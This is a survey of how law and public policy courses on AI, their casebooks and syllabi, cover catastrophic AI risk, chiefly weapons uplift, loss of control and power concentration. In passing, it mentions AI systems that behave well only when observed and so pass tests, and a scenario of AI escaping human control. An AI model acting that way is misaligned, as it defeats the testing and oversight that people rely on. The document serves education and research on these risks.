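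In *Teaching AI Law*, Solove (2026) quotes Margot Kaminski on the book's five parts. The first covers automated systems that make important decisions about people, and the second covers physical harms from machines such as self-driving cars and medical devices. The third is about generative AI, including copyright, the First Amendment and synthetic content, and the fourth is about data privacy. The fifth covers how to regulate AI and new technologies in general. Within the parts, students read cases and statutes that are relevant to AI but weren't written for it, then AI-specific rules from the United States, the EU or elsewhere.

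This plan has no separate part on catastrophic risk. If a chatbot helped someone make a pathogen, the case would involve both generative AI and physical injury, but the topics Kaminski lists under generative AI are copyright, speech and synthetic content, and the part on physical harms covers machines that move or that treat patients. Catastrophic risk is most likely to appear among the AI-specific laws at the end of each part or in the final part on regulation. Kaminski and colleagues posted a new draft table of contents in May 2026, eight months after California enacted SB 53, so teachers can check whether it includes the statute before they adopt the book.

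Even then, the casebook's contents would not reliably show what a class reads. Alicia Solow-Niederman, who taught from a test version of the casebook, told Solove's panel that there is "no one way to teach this topic," even with nominally the same materials. She was teaching her third version of the course. She gives students a technical primer, then the existing law, then what the law could and should be. A teacher could cover frontier models in that last stage whatever the casebook contains.

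Margaret Hu's 1,110-page casebook *AI Law and Policy* (Aspen Publishing, 2025) has 28 chapters in five parts: concepts, regulatory frameworks, constitutional and public law, private law, and the future. Judging by their titles, nine chapters deal mainly with present-day harms. They cover discrimination, privacy, election deepfakes, due process, workers, consumers, product liability, defamation and data protection. No chapter title contains the words "frontier", "catastrophic" or "safety".

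Two chapters at the end of Hu's longer casebook come closest to covering catastrophic risk. Chapter 27, "National Security", could cover anything from export controls to autonomous weapons. Chapter 28, "Humanity and Sustainability", probably has less to do with human survival than its title suggests. Hu's shorter casebook, Aspen Publishing's *Introduction to AI Law and Policy*, ends with a chapter of the same name, and the publisher's list of topics for that book ends with the future of AI labour, research and energy policy. The shorter book has 11 chapters and none on national security, so a class that uses it lacks the most obvious place to discuss weapons uplift.

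Hu's long casebook came out in July 2025, two months before SB 53 became law, so teachers who want to assign the statute must add it themselves or find it in a supplement. Hu published a separate volume of statutes and regulations in 2026. Newer texts would fit well with the casebook's chapters on state and European law. The chapters are modular, so a teacher can drop or reorder them.

Open Casebook's free textbook *AI and the Law* (2024, updated January 2026) is for lawyers and compliance officers. Students who use it build an AI compliance plan for an imaginary corporation, which teaches them to ask what the law requires of a client. Such a plan could include a developer's duty to report a safety incident, but it is less suited to considering whether existing law is too weak to prevent a disaster.

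There is less evidence about law schools outside the United States, which both counts left out. The nearest European counterpart to these books is *The Cambridge Handbook on the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence*, a reference work edited by Nathalie Smuha of KU Leuven in Belgium. It has early chapters on fairness, moral responsibility, and power and sustainability, and its part on law begins with data protection. This order resembles that of the American casebooks, but a handbook is weaker evidence of what students have to read.

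### General courses

Nita Farahany's AI Law and Policy course at Duke is unusually easy to study because Farahany publishes a summary of each class. Duke Law's *AI Law and Policy* describes the Fall 2024 course as an introduction to the field through legislation, complaints and court opinions, with a final exam and group projects. The Fall 2025 version covered technical and geopolitical topics that neither casebook's outline would suggest. Farahany (2025), in *Thinking Freely with Nita Farahany*, lists the topics of classes 4 to 12: open-source models, training data and copyright (two classes), China's retreat from American chips, electricity and computing power, discrimination, transparency, liability, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to see how it might misbehave.

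None of the nine titles names a catastrophic risk, but four of the classes deal with tools that governments or developers can use against one. If a model's weights are public, for example, its developer can't withdraw it after someone finds that it gives useful help with a weapon. Control over chips can limit who trains the most capable models, although Farahany's title for the class on China suggests that it failed there. The red-teaming class covers what happens when an AI system detects that it is being tested. This is a central problem for loss of control, since a model that behaves well only under observation would pass the test. From the titles alone, a coder could count anywhere from zero to four of the nine classes as covering catastrophic risk, and would have to read Farahany's summaries to settle on a number.

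Farahany's follow-on seminar at Duke Law, *Advanced Topics in AI Law and Policy* (Spring 2026), turned to mental privacy, cognitive autonomy and psychological wellbeing. These topics include serious injuries, some already before the courts, but not catastrophic risks as defined here.

The University of Texas course *The Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Fall 2025) had a narrower scope. After a module on the technology and its supply chain, it covered consumer protection (including biased algorithms, deceptive practices and privacy), antitrust and content moderation. Students wrote an investigations memo for the midterm. The final was an "issue spotter", in which they had to identify the legal problems in an invented set of facts. A student could do very well in the course without considering biological weapons or AI systems that escape their developers' control.

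The antitrust module touches on power concentration. Students examined price fixing with AI tools, mergers and monopolies among AI companies, and regulatory tools for reducing market concentration. None of these topics covers the catastrophic case, in which power is so concentrated that regulators can no longer act. Consumer law now applies to the developers of frontier models. Solove quotes the law professor Ryan Calo on the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI, which is based on the agency's long-standing power over unfair and deceptive practices. A consumer law class could use that investigation to examine what frontier developers tell the public about safety.

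Santa Clara Law began a course called "AI Governance" in Spring 2026. Linsey Krolik and Lydia De La Torre teach risk management, bias, privacy, ethics and misuse through laws, policies, frameworks and organisations' own practices (Santa Clara Law, *NEW Course*, 2025). "Misuse" could cover anything from invoice fraud to chemical weapons. AI governance is also the name of the field in which researchers discuss catastrophic risk, but the course description is closer to the work of a company's privacy or compliance office. Florida State University's *AI & The Law*, a seminar taught by two practising lawyers, has a similar outlook. It covers regulatory agencies, data privacy, intellectual property, and contract and tort liability, with attention to the risks for clients.

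The University of Houston offers two AI law courses in Fall 2026, back to back on the same mornings. Levine and Todd, two practising lawyers, teach the first, and Peter Salib teaches the second. According to his university biography, *Peter N. Salib*, he studies how law can reduce existential risk from advanced AI, co-directs the Center for Law & AI Risk and advises the Center for AI Safety.

The outline for the University of Houston's *Law and Artificial Intelligence* begins with AI systems that influence pre-trial detention, policing and which job candidates get interviews. Salib (2026) asks students to buy one book, Janelle Shane's *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, a popular introduction to the odd ways machine learning goes wrong, published in 2019, before ChatGPT. The book is about systems that do what their designers asked for instead of what they wanted, which could lead naturally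 into loss of control, and the linked readings may well cover that topic. But a researcher who guessed a course's emphasis from its teacher's publications could easily be wrong.

A general course can also cover frontier risk by having students debate a bill. In 2024 Colarusso had students at Suffolk University run simulated trials and appeals in ten invented cases and debate proposed laws. These included California's frontier model bill, as well as the federal NO FAKES Act and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which both concern digital imitations of people's voices or likenesses. By Fall 2026, Colarusso's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* had reduced the cases to six and kept the legislative debates. Because someone has to oppose each bill, students are sure to hear a counter-argument, which a session on catastrophic risk can easily lack. However, catastrophic risk still gets only a small share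 of the semester, because the frontier model bill is one of several.

### National security courses

Courses on AI and national security come closer to covering weapons uplift. The University of Texas course *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* met on four Fridays between January and April 2026. Students first learned to classify AI systems, then considered whether using them in intelligence, law enforcement and armed conflict is lawful and wise. The class also covered AI's effects on online information, cybersecurity and terrorism, possible government responses, and competition with China. Boston University's *Artificial Intelligence & National Security* has a description that matches nearly sentence for sentence, so the two are better counted as one course design than as independent evidence of what law schools favour.

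The course description is at least as much about what the government may do with AI as about what others might do with it, although terrorism is the topic where a teacher would most naturally ask whether AI helps an attacker make a weapon. Students who learn the limits on AI surveillance learn something relevant to power concentration, even if the syllabus never uses that term.

The subtitle of Stanford Law School's *AI & National Security* lists "frontier capabilities", data, infrastructure and great-power competition. The course covers competition between the United States and China and the strategic importance of data, computing power and energy. The possible monopolist here is a country, so the course raises a question about power on a different scale from the one in Texas's antitrust module. Depending on the sessions, students may also study a developer or an official who takes power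 at home. The course is worth two units and admits 20 students by lottery.

### Frazier's template syllabus

Kevin Frazier's *A template syllabus*, on Open Casebook, sets out a 16-week course on catastrophic AI risk that other teachers are free to use and alter. Students begin with the potentially catastrophic consequences of developing AI without adequate rules, then study specific risks, and end with the legal tools for reducing them. Frazier warns that the course is neither technical nor doctrinal, and describes its graduates as "AI emergency planners".

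Frazier says the template is also meant to draw more early-career professionals into AI safety, produce more scholarship, and build a network of professors who teach the subject, which he calls "field building". He thanks the Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation that has since become the Institute for Law & AI, for encouraging and informing the work; the acknowledgement doesn't mention money. Most law courses also recruit for a field to some degree, since a tax course produces tax lawyers. But this aim gives teachers a reason to check whether the template's readings include work by people who think the danger is exaggerated.

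The grading is the most carefully developed part:

| Assignment | Share of grade |
|---|---|
| Literature review on a risk | 15% |
| Policy memo to a named official or other decision-maker | 30% |
| Ten-minute pitch of the proposal, which classmates score | 15% |
| Two best threat-analysis exercises | 25% |
| Five-minute news briefing | 5% |
| Participation | 10% |

A threat-analysis exercise is a two-to-four-page memo on one of the threats in the course. The student identifies the factors that make the threat more or less likely, the people or institutions that could change those factors, and the actions open to them. The student then sets out the legal basis for each action, the legal barriers to it, and a way to get the actors to take it. If the threat were the theft of model weights, one factor would be the developer's security, the actors would include the developer and a regulator,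 and one action would be a mandatory security standard. The student would then have to find a statute that lets the regulator impose the standard and explain what would persuade the regulator to do so.

The exercise forces students to move from a frightening scenario to a decision that a particular person could make. The policy memo also emphasizes the response, with 15 of the 30 points for how well the proposal responds to the risk and how well the student evaluates the proposal's likely effect, and 10 for the analysis of the risk. Neither assignment requires students to ask whether the threat is real. A teacher could correct this by also asking students to give the best reason to think the threat's probability is negligible.

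The project that accounts for 60% of the grade may address a short-term or a long-term risk. One student could write about biased hiring software and another about engineered viruses, so the share of graded work on catastrophe would differ between them. That freedom is an advantage for teachers who worry about pushing students toward one side, but it means a researcher measuring emphasis can learn only the maximum possible share from the assignment sheet.

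Frazier organises the second unit, Open Casebook's *AI and [specific areas of law]*, by legal field. Students read about free speech, administrative law, international law, liability and contracts, and consider how each might help or obstruct efforts to reduce AI risks. In the speech session, they consider whether the First Amendment could undermine such efforts, and one reading discusses a possible constitutional "right to compute". The administrative law session includes an article on the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's rule that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. These readings provide serious objections to the remedies, and the threat exercises also call for such objections under legal barriers.

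Contract law offers one way to introduce loss of control. In one reading, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare the instructions that designers give an AI system to an incomplete contract. The parties to a contract can't foresee every circumstance, so courts and social norms fill the gaps. Designers can't write every circumstance into a system's objective either, but no court interprets the objective as they would have wanted. Law students learn about incomplete contracts in their first year, so they can understand the technical problem without mathematics. The international law session covers autonomous weapons, critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. None of the unit's guiding questions is about power concentration.

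The unit is a draft. Frazier urges teachers to rely heavily on the exercises, but only one of the unit's five sessions has an exercise, in which small groups design an agency to oversee AI. The latest dated reading is from September 2023, so the unit includes neither SB 53 nor the final text of the EU's AI Act. Its readings on possible agencies and liability rules now need to be taught alongside the enacted laws. Nobody has published a count of the teachers who use the template, and the email list meant to connect them had not formally launched when Frazier wrote the introduction.

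Frazier's later teaching materials cover other subjects. A 2024 casebook on Open Casebook, *AI and Law: Unleashing and Restraining AI*, covers consumer protection, competition and corporate practices, and its description resembles that of the Fall 2025 course at Texas. The University of Texas' *AI Innovation, Law, and Policy* (2025) describes a Spring 2026 course in which Frazier's students spent four weeks on innovation governance, statutory interpretation and policy analysis. They then worked on current policy debates and wrote a 20-to-25-page analysis for a real client, such as an agency, a nonprofit or a technology company. The client's problem might or might not involve catastrophic risk, so the course's emphasis depended partly on which clients signed up.

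### Two frontier courses at Harvard

Harvard's *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance: The AI Triad* ran in Spring 2026. Guests speak for the accelerationists, the safetyists and the skeptics, and students learn to compare the assumptions behind each position. According to Harvard Law School's course page, students begin with an intensive technical introduction and try some of the most advanced models to see what worries some of their developers. Later they design interventions in public policy, company policy, standards, institutions or engineering.

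The course has no exam and the research paper is optional, so a student may engage with catastrophic risk every week without handing in a long paper on it. For this reason the course loses a point on the depth test that Frazier's template earns, though the Triad earns a point for counter-argument that the template partly misses.

The three camps are a simplification. Curl, in *AI Policy and the Legal System*, credits the triad to the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain and adds a fourth group, the "normalists", to make a grid. One axis is whether AI will be mostly good or bad, and the other is whether it has precedents, like the internet, or is entirely new. Accelerationists and safetyists agree that AI is unprecedented but disagree about the outcome. Skeptics and normalists both think AI has precedents, but the normalists are more hopeful. The normalists' main text is *AI as Normal Technology*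 by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI's effects on society depend on how quickly people and institutions adopt it, and that adoption is slower than invention.

The fourth camp is useful in a law school because it separates two questions that the triad combines. A student may doubt that AI is about to transform everything without being particularly interested in bias. A normalist could support incident reporting and liability for frontier developers for the same reasons that apply to airlines or drug companies.

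Some of the legal material is private law. The Berkman Klein Center lists talks by Tyler Whitmer on impact litigation for safe AI and by Gabriel Weil on tort law. In impact litigation, lawyers choose a case to change a rule or an institution's behaviour as well as to help their client. Because no developer could pay for the worst disasters, Weil wants courts to add punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the danger. Suppose an accident does $10 million of damage, and accidents of that kind have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $100 billion loss that nobody could collect. The expected uncollectable loss is $100 million. A court would need some basis for the one-in-a-thousand estimate, but it could then add the $100 million to the $10 million, making the developer pay for the risk while it still had the money.

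In Fall 2025, Lawrence Lessig and Jack Goldsmith taught a course that was almost entirely about public law. Berkman Klein Center's *‘We don’t know what the risks are’* lists the course as "Legal Architecture for AI National Security Contingencies" and calls the danger the "runaway threat". Harvard Law Bulletin's *‘We don’t know what the risks are’* (2026) describes an attempt to work out, before it is too late, the law's role in cybersecurity, surveillance, and crisis authorities (powers that a government may use only in an emergency).

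If nobody could stop an AI system, cybersecurity law would bear on who must protect the computers it might break into and who must report a break-in. Surveillance law would limit how far an agency could search private networks for copies of the system. Emergency powers would determine whether a president could order a company to shut down a data centre, and for how long. Students can answer these questions from statutes and constitutional cases without first agreeing on how likely such an emergency is.

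The same powers could also help a government escape the checks on it. An official with authority to search every network and seize any data centre in an AI emergency would have much of what a power grab requires. A course on crisis authorities is therefore a good place to teach loss of control and power concentration together, though the course's title and stated themes emphasize loss of control.

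### Which risks reach which students

The table shows each course's coverage of the three catastrophic risks, judged from course descriptions, class titles and, for the template, the readings in its second unit.

| Course | Weapons uplift | Loss of control | Power concentration | Main legal material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke, Fall 2025 | Possible, through open models and chips | Probable, through red-teaming | Not named | Copyright, technology controls, discrimination law, liability |
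| Texas, general course, Fall 2025 | Not named | Not named | Market dominance only | Consumer, privacy and antitrust law; platform regulation |
| Santa Clara, Spring 2026 | Possible, as "misuse" | Not named | Not named | Governance frameworks and company policies |
| Texas and Boston, national security | Probable, through terrorism and cybersecurity | Not named | Indirect, through limits on state use of AI | Law on intelligence, policing and armed conflict |
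| Stanford, national security | Possible, as "frontier capabilities" | Possible, as "frontier capabilities" | Between countries | National security law and policy |
| Frazier's template, unit 2 | Cyberattacks | Covered, through contract law | Not named | Speech, administrative, international, liability and contract law |
| Harvard, AI Triad, Spring 2026 | Possible, in the safetyist view | Probable, in the safetyist view | Not named | Tort law, litigation, corporate governance |
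| Harvard, Lessig and Goldsmith, Fall 2025 | Possible, through cybersecurity | Central | Indirect, through emergency powers | Cybersecurity, surveillance and emergency law |

Loss of control has the widest range of legal material, from contracts to emergency powers. Material on biological and chemical weapons is hard to find, even in the courses about frontier risk. None of the descriptions in the table mentions these weapons, though George Mason's general course assigns 18 pages on them. Some of the other courses surely discuss them in class, but the outlines contain no model session on the law of biosecurity and AI. Coverage of power concentration is even worse, since the only course to address it directly treats it as a problem for competition authorities.

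The courses that cover catastrophic risk the most admit the fewest students. Stanford limits its class to 20. The AI Triad course required an application by the end of October for a spring start, and its teachers preferred students who had taken a technology course. Frazier expected students in the Spring 2026 class at Texas to have taken a course on AI or another emerging technology. Levine and Todd's course at Houston has no prerequisites, and Duke's general course requires only that American students have finished their first year. At a school with a single AI course, two well-chosen sessions on catastrophic risk would reach students who would not apply for a frontier seminar.

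## What public policy and international affairs courses assign

Schools of public policy and international affairs train people who will run agencies, advise ministers or negotiate with other governments. Their teachers assign fewer court opinions than law professors do, and more government strategies, think-tank reports and policy memos. Catastrophic risk should fit more easily into a policy course than into a doctrinal law course, because memos, unlike court opinions, can deal with disasters that have never happened. Some policy teachers do spend more time on it, but much depends on whether the course is a general survey or covers government use of AI or security.

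### Stanford's twenty lectures

Stanford's general course had no prerequisites, and in Autumn 2025 students could take it through law, computer science, communication or political science. A law professor, a political theorist and two computer scientists taught it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025) lists the readings for all 20 lectures, which ran twice a week for ten weeks.

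| Week | Lectures | Readings closest to catastrophic risk, by title |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Competing visions of AI; how governments handled earlier technologies | *AI 2027*; optional works on extreme AI risks and the atomic bomb |
| 2 | Technical foundations; bias and fairness | None |
| 3 | Democracy and disinformation; privacy | None |
| 4 | EU law; US law | The EU code of practice; California's SB 53 |
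| 5 | Approaches in the rest of the world; labour, competition and antitrust | Two articles on competition and monopoly |
| 6 | Hardware and energy; national security and international governance | Works on chip controls and the AI race |
| 7 | Governance inside companies; evaluations of AI models | Anthropic's safety policy; an article on whether such policies work |
| 8 | Data, transparency and access; copyright and free speech | A paper on the risks of open-sourcing highly capable models |
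| 9 | AI agents; what it means to be human | A report on risks from interacting agents |
| 10 | Antitrust and defamation; ethics, existential risk and long-term visions | A review of the evidence for existential risk; *Superintelligence Strategy* |

The required reading for the first lecture includes two opposed forecasts. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a 71-page scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and, in one ending, escape human control. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 41-page essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, supplies the normalists' main arguments. Every student therefore reads about loss of control in the first week, along with a serious argument against expecting it soon.

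One lecture in the second week is entirely about bias and lists 218 pages of reading. Students learn competing mathematical definitions of fairness and compare them with civil rights law. A lecture on privacy a week later lists 129 pages, including a formal opinion by the EU's data protection authorities. The three readings whose titles most clearly indicate a catastrophic subject (*AI 2027*, the review of existential risk and *Superintelligence Strategy*) total 118 pages. Adding the EU code, SB 53, the report on interacting agents and the two readings on company safety policies raises that to 257, although parts of the EU code deal with transparency and copyright. Both totals are lower than the 347 pages listed for bias and privacy alone. Page counts are only a rough guide to what students read, because the lecture on labour and competition lists at least 271 pages and few will finish them.

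The final lecture covers existential risk, ethics, the hope of eradicating disease, and the possibility that AI will turn out to be an ordinary technology. Its 16 readings range from *Superintelligence Strategy* to an Ursula Le Guin short story. According to a note in the syllabus, the list combines readings from two previous sessions, so the teachers apparently merged two planned lectures into one.

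Law students may miss the lecture on existential risk, because Persily and colleagues do not expect them at the last two lectures, which clash with the law school's reading period. This scheduling clash does not indicate how the teachers rank the subject. The readings on antitrust and defamation mostly repeat those of weeks 5 and 8, but the readings on existential risk appear nowhere else in the course. A law student who skips both lectures will still have read *AI 2027*, and may write the required 25-page paper on any topic in the course, including existential risk.

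For the other students, a philosophy paper and a group policy memo make up 60% of the grade, and both are due before the lectures on agents and existential risk. Another 30% comes from a "technical governance lab", due two days after the last lecture. Students choose a capability of an AI model, such as deception, persuasion or fairness, criticise the existing tests for it and design a better one. Depending on that choice, a student can do substantial graded work on a problem central to loss of control (deception) or to discrimination (fairness).

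Loss of control would provisionally score four points at Stanford on the five-question depth test. *AI 2027* describes a mechanism, the review in the last week covers the evidence, the statutes and company policies are instruments someone could use, and *AI as Normal Technology* gives the counter-argument. The fifth point, for graded work, depends on the student's choice of topic. Loss of control scored one point at George Mason.

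Weapons uplift gets less coverage, with no lecture or reading that has biological or chemical weapons in its title. The summary of the national security lecture mentions misuse and dual-use models (models with both civilian and military uses), but its required readings are about chip exports, rivalry with China and international institutions. The only titles on power concentration are about antitrust. Students could still raise the concentration of political power on the first day, since the other ending of *AI 2027* leaves a small committee in charge of the most powerful systems.

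### Other general courses

A course description may not show how much attention the course gives to catastrophic risk. Persily and colleagues describe their course in terms of historical analogues, legal debates, technical problems and emerging models of governance, and don't mention catastrophe, while Harvard Kennedy School describes DPI-685 as covering "existential and frontier concerns". The Harvard course may pay more attention to catastrophic risk, but the two have a great deal in common. Both cover technical foundations, EU and American law, labour markets and the geopolitics of computing power, and both treat evaluations of AI models as a tool of governance.

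The Kennedy School will also start a technology concentration in its master's in public policy and has hired Stephen Casper to teach methods courses and electives on AI governance, according to the Harvard Gazette's *How AI may change public policy, how we lead* (2026). Two of Casper's papers, one on access for AI auditors and one on the pitfalls of waiting for evidence before regulating, are already on the Stanford reading list.

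At Chicago's Harris School, each session of Uhl's (2025) *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* includes a short lecture, a discussion and a debate on case studies. The debates should ensure that somebody challenges the readings. Week 3 covers only fairness and bias, while week 8 combines long-term risk, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence with geopolitics and the choice between models of governance. Students also write a policy memo on an AI problem they choose, worth 40% of the grade.

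Week 5 of Uhl's course at Chicago, "Autonomy, Control & the Impact of AI on Freedom", covers nudging, surveillance capitalism and the manipulation of consumers and voters. These topics concern AI's influence over people, but a researcher who coded by headings might count the week as covering loss of human control over AI.

*Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Reilly, 2026) is a comparable course for undergraduates and graduate students at Syracuse University's Maxwell School. One session covers both data privacy and algorithmic bias, and another covers "Singularities, xRisk, & AGI" ("xRisk" is short for existential risk). Six formal debates make up 30% of the grade, and the last takes place two days after the session on existential risk. If the debates count equally and the last one takes its motion from that session, existential risk would account for about 5% of the grade.

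The table shows where the two groups of subjects come in five courses with full schedules.

| Course | Bias, discrimination or privacy | Long-term or existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, Autumn 2025 | Lectures 4 and 6 of 20 | Lecture 20 |
| Chicago Harris, Spring 2025 | Week 3 of 9 | Week 8, before a writing workshop |
| Syracuse Maxwell, Spring 2026 | Session 8 of 28 | Session 25, before the last debate and final presentations |
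| Princeton, Fall 2024 | Meetings 3 and 7 of 12 | No session |
| NYU Wagner, Fall 2024 | Sessions 9 and 10 of 14 | No session |

All three courses that cover long-term risk make it the last new topic of the term, while bias and privacy come in the first third. Students who pick a paper topic at midterm will have studied discrimination in some depth but, at Chicago and Syracuse, will not yet have reached the session on existential risk. A late session is also the easiest to lose, as the law students' calendar at Stanford shows.

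Princeton's course is the closest of these to a law school seminar. Henderson (2024) organises *Artificial Intelligence, Law, & Public Policy* by legal field. The five required texts for the class on discrimination include the government's complaint against Meta over housing advertisements, the settlement that followed, and *Mobley v. Workday*. No session covers loss of control. Henderson taught technical AI safety and alignment separately the following spring, in a graduate computer science course that a policy student might not think of taking.

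The Princeton course covers catastrophic risk through existing fields of law. Students read a guide to liability for large-scale AI damage, by the think tank RAND, for the class on tort liability. They may also skim another RAND study for the class on national security. That study tested whether AI chatbots helped teams plan a biological attack, and found no significant difference between plans made with and without them. It used 2023 models, so a teacher who assigns it today needs to add newer evidence, such as the inconclusive tests that led developers to add safeguards in 2025.

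Karen Kornbluh, a former director of the White House's national AI office, is teaching a Fall 2026 seminar at Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs. It begins with AI "boomers" and "doomers" and then turns to specific policy problems. Columbia University's *Algorithmic Republic* (2026) lists eight: risky decision-making, safety, privacy, intellectual property, liability, competition, geopolitics and employment. The seminar is worth only 1.5 points, and all 25 places were taken by mid-August. Columbia University's *Artificial Intelligence in Public Policy* (2026) describes a separate course that introduces machine learning and its applications. This technical course counts towards the core skills requirement for Columbia's master's students, so it is better placed to reach those with no special interest in regulation.

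Policy teachers come closer than law teachers to treating power concentration as more than a competition problem. Henderson asks students which tools could constrain concentrated power as automation spreads, and whether they should be used. The readings for that class cover Amazon, rent-setting software, employment law and a contract for AI voice actors, so they mostly support economic answers. But in the class on national security, Henderson asks how to balance the government's growing powers over AI against the need to contain its risks, and assigns an article on how security exemptions weaken AI rules. At Syracuse, a session on AI and authoritarianism comes just before the one on existential risk.

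In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (Harvard GSD, 2026), the Kennedy School philosopher Mathias Risse begins with the moral status of artificial minds and three ethical frameworks, then argues that ethics can't guide governance without political theory. The course runs from algorithms that decide bail and visas to a possible intelligence explosion, and leaves open whether democratic self-government will survive. Stanford (2026) offers a political science summer course on the politics of generative AI that covers corporate power and lobbying. None of these outlines mentions a small group using AI to seize a government, but a teacher could add that case to any of them without restructuring the course.

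### Courses on using and managing AI

Many future officials will buy or supervise AI systems but never write a law about them. Kleiner (2024) planned a Fall 2024 course for them at NYU's Wagner School, *Generative AI in the Public Sector*. Students learned to write prompts and proposed a tool for a government agency. They then discussed bias, data rights, accountability and transparency in separate sessions, but no session covered catastrophic risk.

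One of Kleiner's assignments shows how a course can leave out catastrophic risk without anyone deciding to. Each student presents a real case of AI in the public or nonprofit sector, covering its intent, its consequences, who was held accountable, and what happened afterwards. This format suits a faulty benefits algorithm but excludes an AI-assisted pandemic, because none has happened. The next assignment, a proposal for standards, leaves room for future dangers, although Kleiner's examples are control over personal data, bias, and the involvement of affected people in design.

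*Technology, AI, and Ethics in Policy and Public Administration*, a Purdue course (Schiff, 2024), covers the workings of agencies in more depth. Students read about caseworkers' discretion, procurement, auditing, health care, education and services for homeless people. Several readings are empirical, including one on how frontline workers and people without housing see the AI used in homeless services and another on how automation changes how inspectors and other officials enforce rules. These subjects would probably score well on the depth test for mechanism and evidence. The only class debate, worth 10% of the grade, is about automation and work.

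One first-week reading, a 2002 article by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, bears on power concentration. It describes how computer systems move discretion from the officials who meet citizens to the people who design the systems. If software makes the decisions, far fewer officials can refuse an unlawful order. Schiff assigns the article for a session on the path "from e-government to AI-government", and a teacher could use it to explain why automated administration might weaken a check on rulers.

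Purdue's online corporate governance course, *Organizational Governance of Technology and AI* (Schiff and Shankar, 2026), focuses on what a company needs, covering data systems, soft law, regulation, internal policies, procurement, audits and future trends. Judging by titles, the only reading on extreme risk is an optional *Wired* article about why the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton became a "doomer". In an earlier optional talk, *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think*, Sasha Luccioni argues for attention to present harms. The required readings cover neither side of that dispute, but they do include a well-known study of racial bias in a health care algorithm.

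For the main assignment, Purdue students act as head of AI governance at a publicly traded company and write a strategy for its board. The outline, report and presentation make up half the grade. In Spring 2026 the requirement that the company be publicly traded ruled out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were privately held, though a student could choose Google's parent company and write about frontier models. Most listed companies buy AI from someone else, and their boards worry more about lawsuits and failed projects than about a developer losing control of a model.

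Carnegie Mellon's course for policymakers is harder to classify. It lists principles from the OECD and UNESCO, national strategies, a side-by-side comparison of privacy and AI risk assessment, and a long case study in which students follow the development of an AI policy. Its teachers are Pam Dixon, who runs the World Privacy Forum, and Stephanie Ifayemi, who leads policy work at the Partnership on AI. The list of frameworks also includes the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks. Students who read the principles closely will encounter those risks, though the class may not discuss them if it only compares frameworks.

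Carnegie Mellon University's Heinz College also publishes four free courses for public-sector professionals. The responsible AI course in its *Public-Sector AI Curriculum* teaches the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency, along with bias, fairness, explainability, privacy and security. Other schools can adapt these materials at no cost, so the college's choice of topics could spread further than that of a single seminar.

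### Schools outside the United States

Public evidence from other countries consists mostly of course descriptions, which vary widely even within one institution. In June 2024, Nie taught a course at Sciences Po, the French university for political and social science, that followed the governance curriculum of BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people to work on AI safety (Nie, 2024, *AI Governance*). Nie published the slides and activities for other teachers to adapt. The course is a rare example of a university policy course based on a curriculum from the AI safety field.

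The catalogue of UCEAP, the University of California's study-abroad programme, lists two other Sciences Po courses. *AI Governance* describes a law seminar that covers regulation, industry standards and ethical principles, and ends with the question of whether the race for AI will thwart attempts to regulate it. "Alignment" in the seminar's title seems to mean the fit between ethics, law and industry norms. In AI safety, the word usually means making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. *Artificial Intelligence in Policy Making* describes a course on how governments adopt AI in health, education, security and climate policy, and whether the public benefits.

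The University of Oxford plans to admit the first students to its *MSc in Law, Governance and Artificial Intelligence* in 2027–28. The degree emphasises accountability, fairness, public value and democratic oversight, without naming any catastrophic risk. Students will finish with a group project that uses AI or computation to address a legal, governance or social problem. The project gives them more practice at building useful tools than at judging whether others should be allowed to build them. Electives from the law faculty and the politics department could change the balance considerably.

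Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government received a grant from Open Philanthropy in January 2025 to study how to protect advanced AI systems from attack. The research would make good teaching material because theft of a frontier model could contribute to any of the three catastrophic risks, but the grant isn't evidence that courses assign it.

Berlin's Hertie School offered *Artificial Intelligence in Government* under management and organisation in Fall 2020, according to a draft syllabus (Hammerschmid and Jankin, 2020). The University of the Philippines has a public administration course on AI's ethical, social and economic implications (University of the Philippines Diliman, *The Policy Process*). At Cologne, *Digitalization & AI* (Hetzer, 2025) approaches the AI Act through the politics of the European Union. In Taiwan, the seminar at National Tsing Hua University dates to 2017, five years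 before ChatGPT, according to *Artificial Intelligence Law & Policy* (Lin, 2024). These examples show that public administration and regulation are common ways into the subject. They don't cover schools in China, India or Singapore, and too few of them include readings to compare emphasis between countries.

### Whether security courses reach catastrophic risk

Public administration courses mostly stay with procurement and fairness, as expected. The three full syllabi from Wagner and Purdue contain only one article on extreme risk, and it is optional. The Heinz, Sciences Po and Philippine descriptions of courses on public-sector AI name none. This is partly a matter of definition, since a course on how agencies use AI starts from systems they already have.

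As expected, security courses do cover weapons. Harvard Kennedy School offers IGA-226, taught by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who was President Biden's homeland security adviser. The course covers existential and catastrophic risks in general, and its description lists AI-enabled biological threats alongside nuclear proliferation. Students simulate high-level decisions and write policy analyses, both individually and in groups. They also consider how the emerging technologies that make a threat worse may be needed to counter it. AI is only one source of danger in the course, so a student might spend more time on nuclear weapons or natural pandemics than on frontier models.

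Courses on rivalry between countries are a less reliable way to introduce students to catastrophic risk. In IGA-550, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, compares how the United States, China and other countries try to benefit from AI and manage its risks. According to Harvard Kennedy School, the course covers public investment, national champions, export controls and guardrails, and students take the role of decision-makers in debates. It also covers the AI safety summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023, where governments discussed the dangers of frontier models. One student told the Harvard Gazette that the class heard views ranging from sceptical to optimistic. But students can spend weeks debating chip exports in terms of which country is ahead, without asking whether either might lose control of its AI systems.

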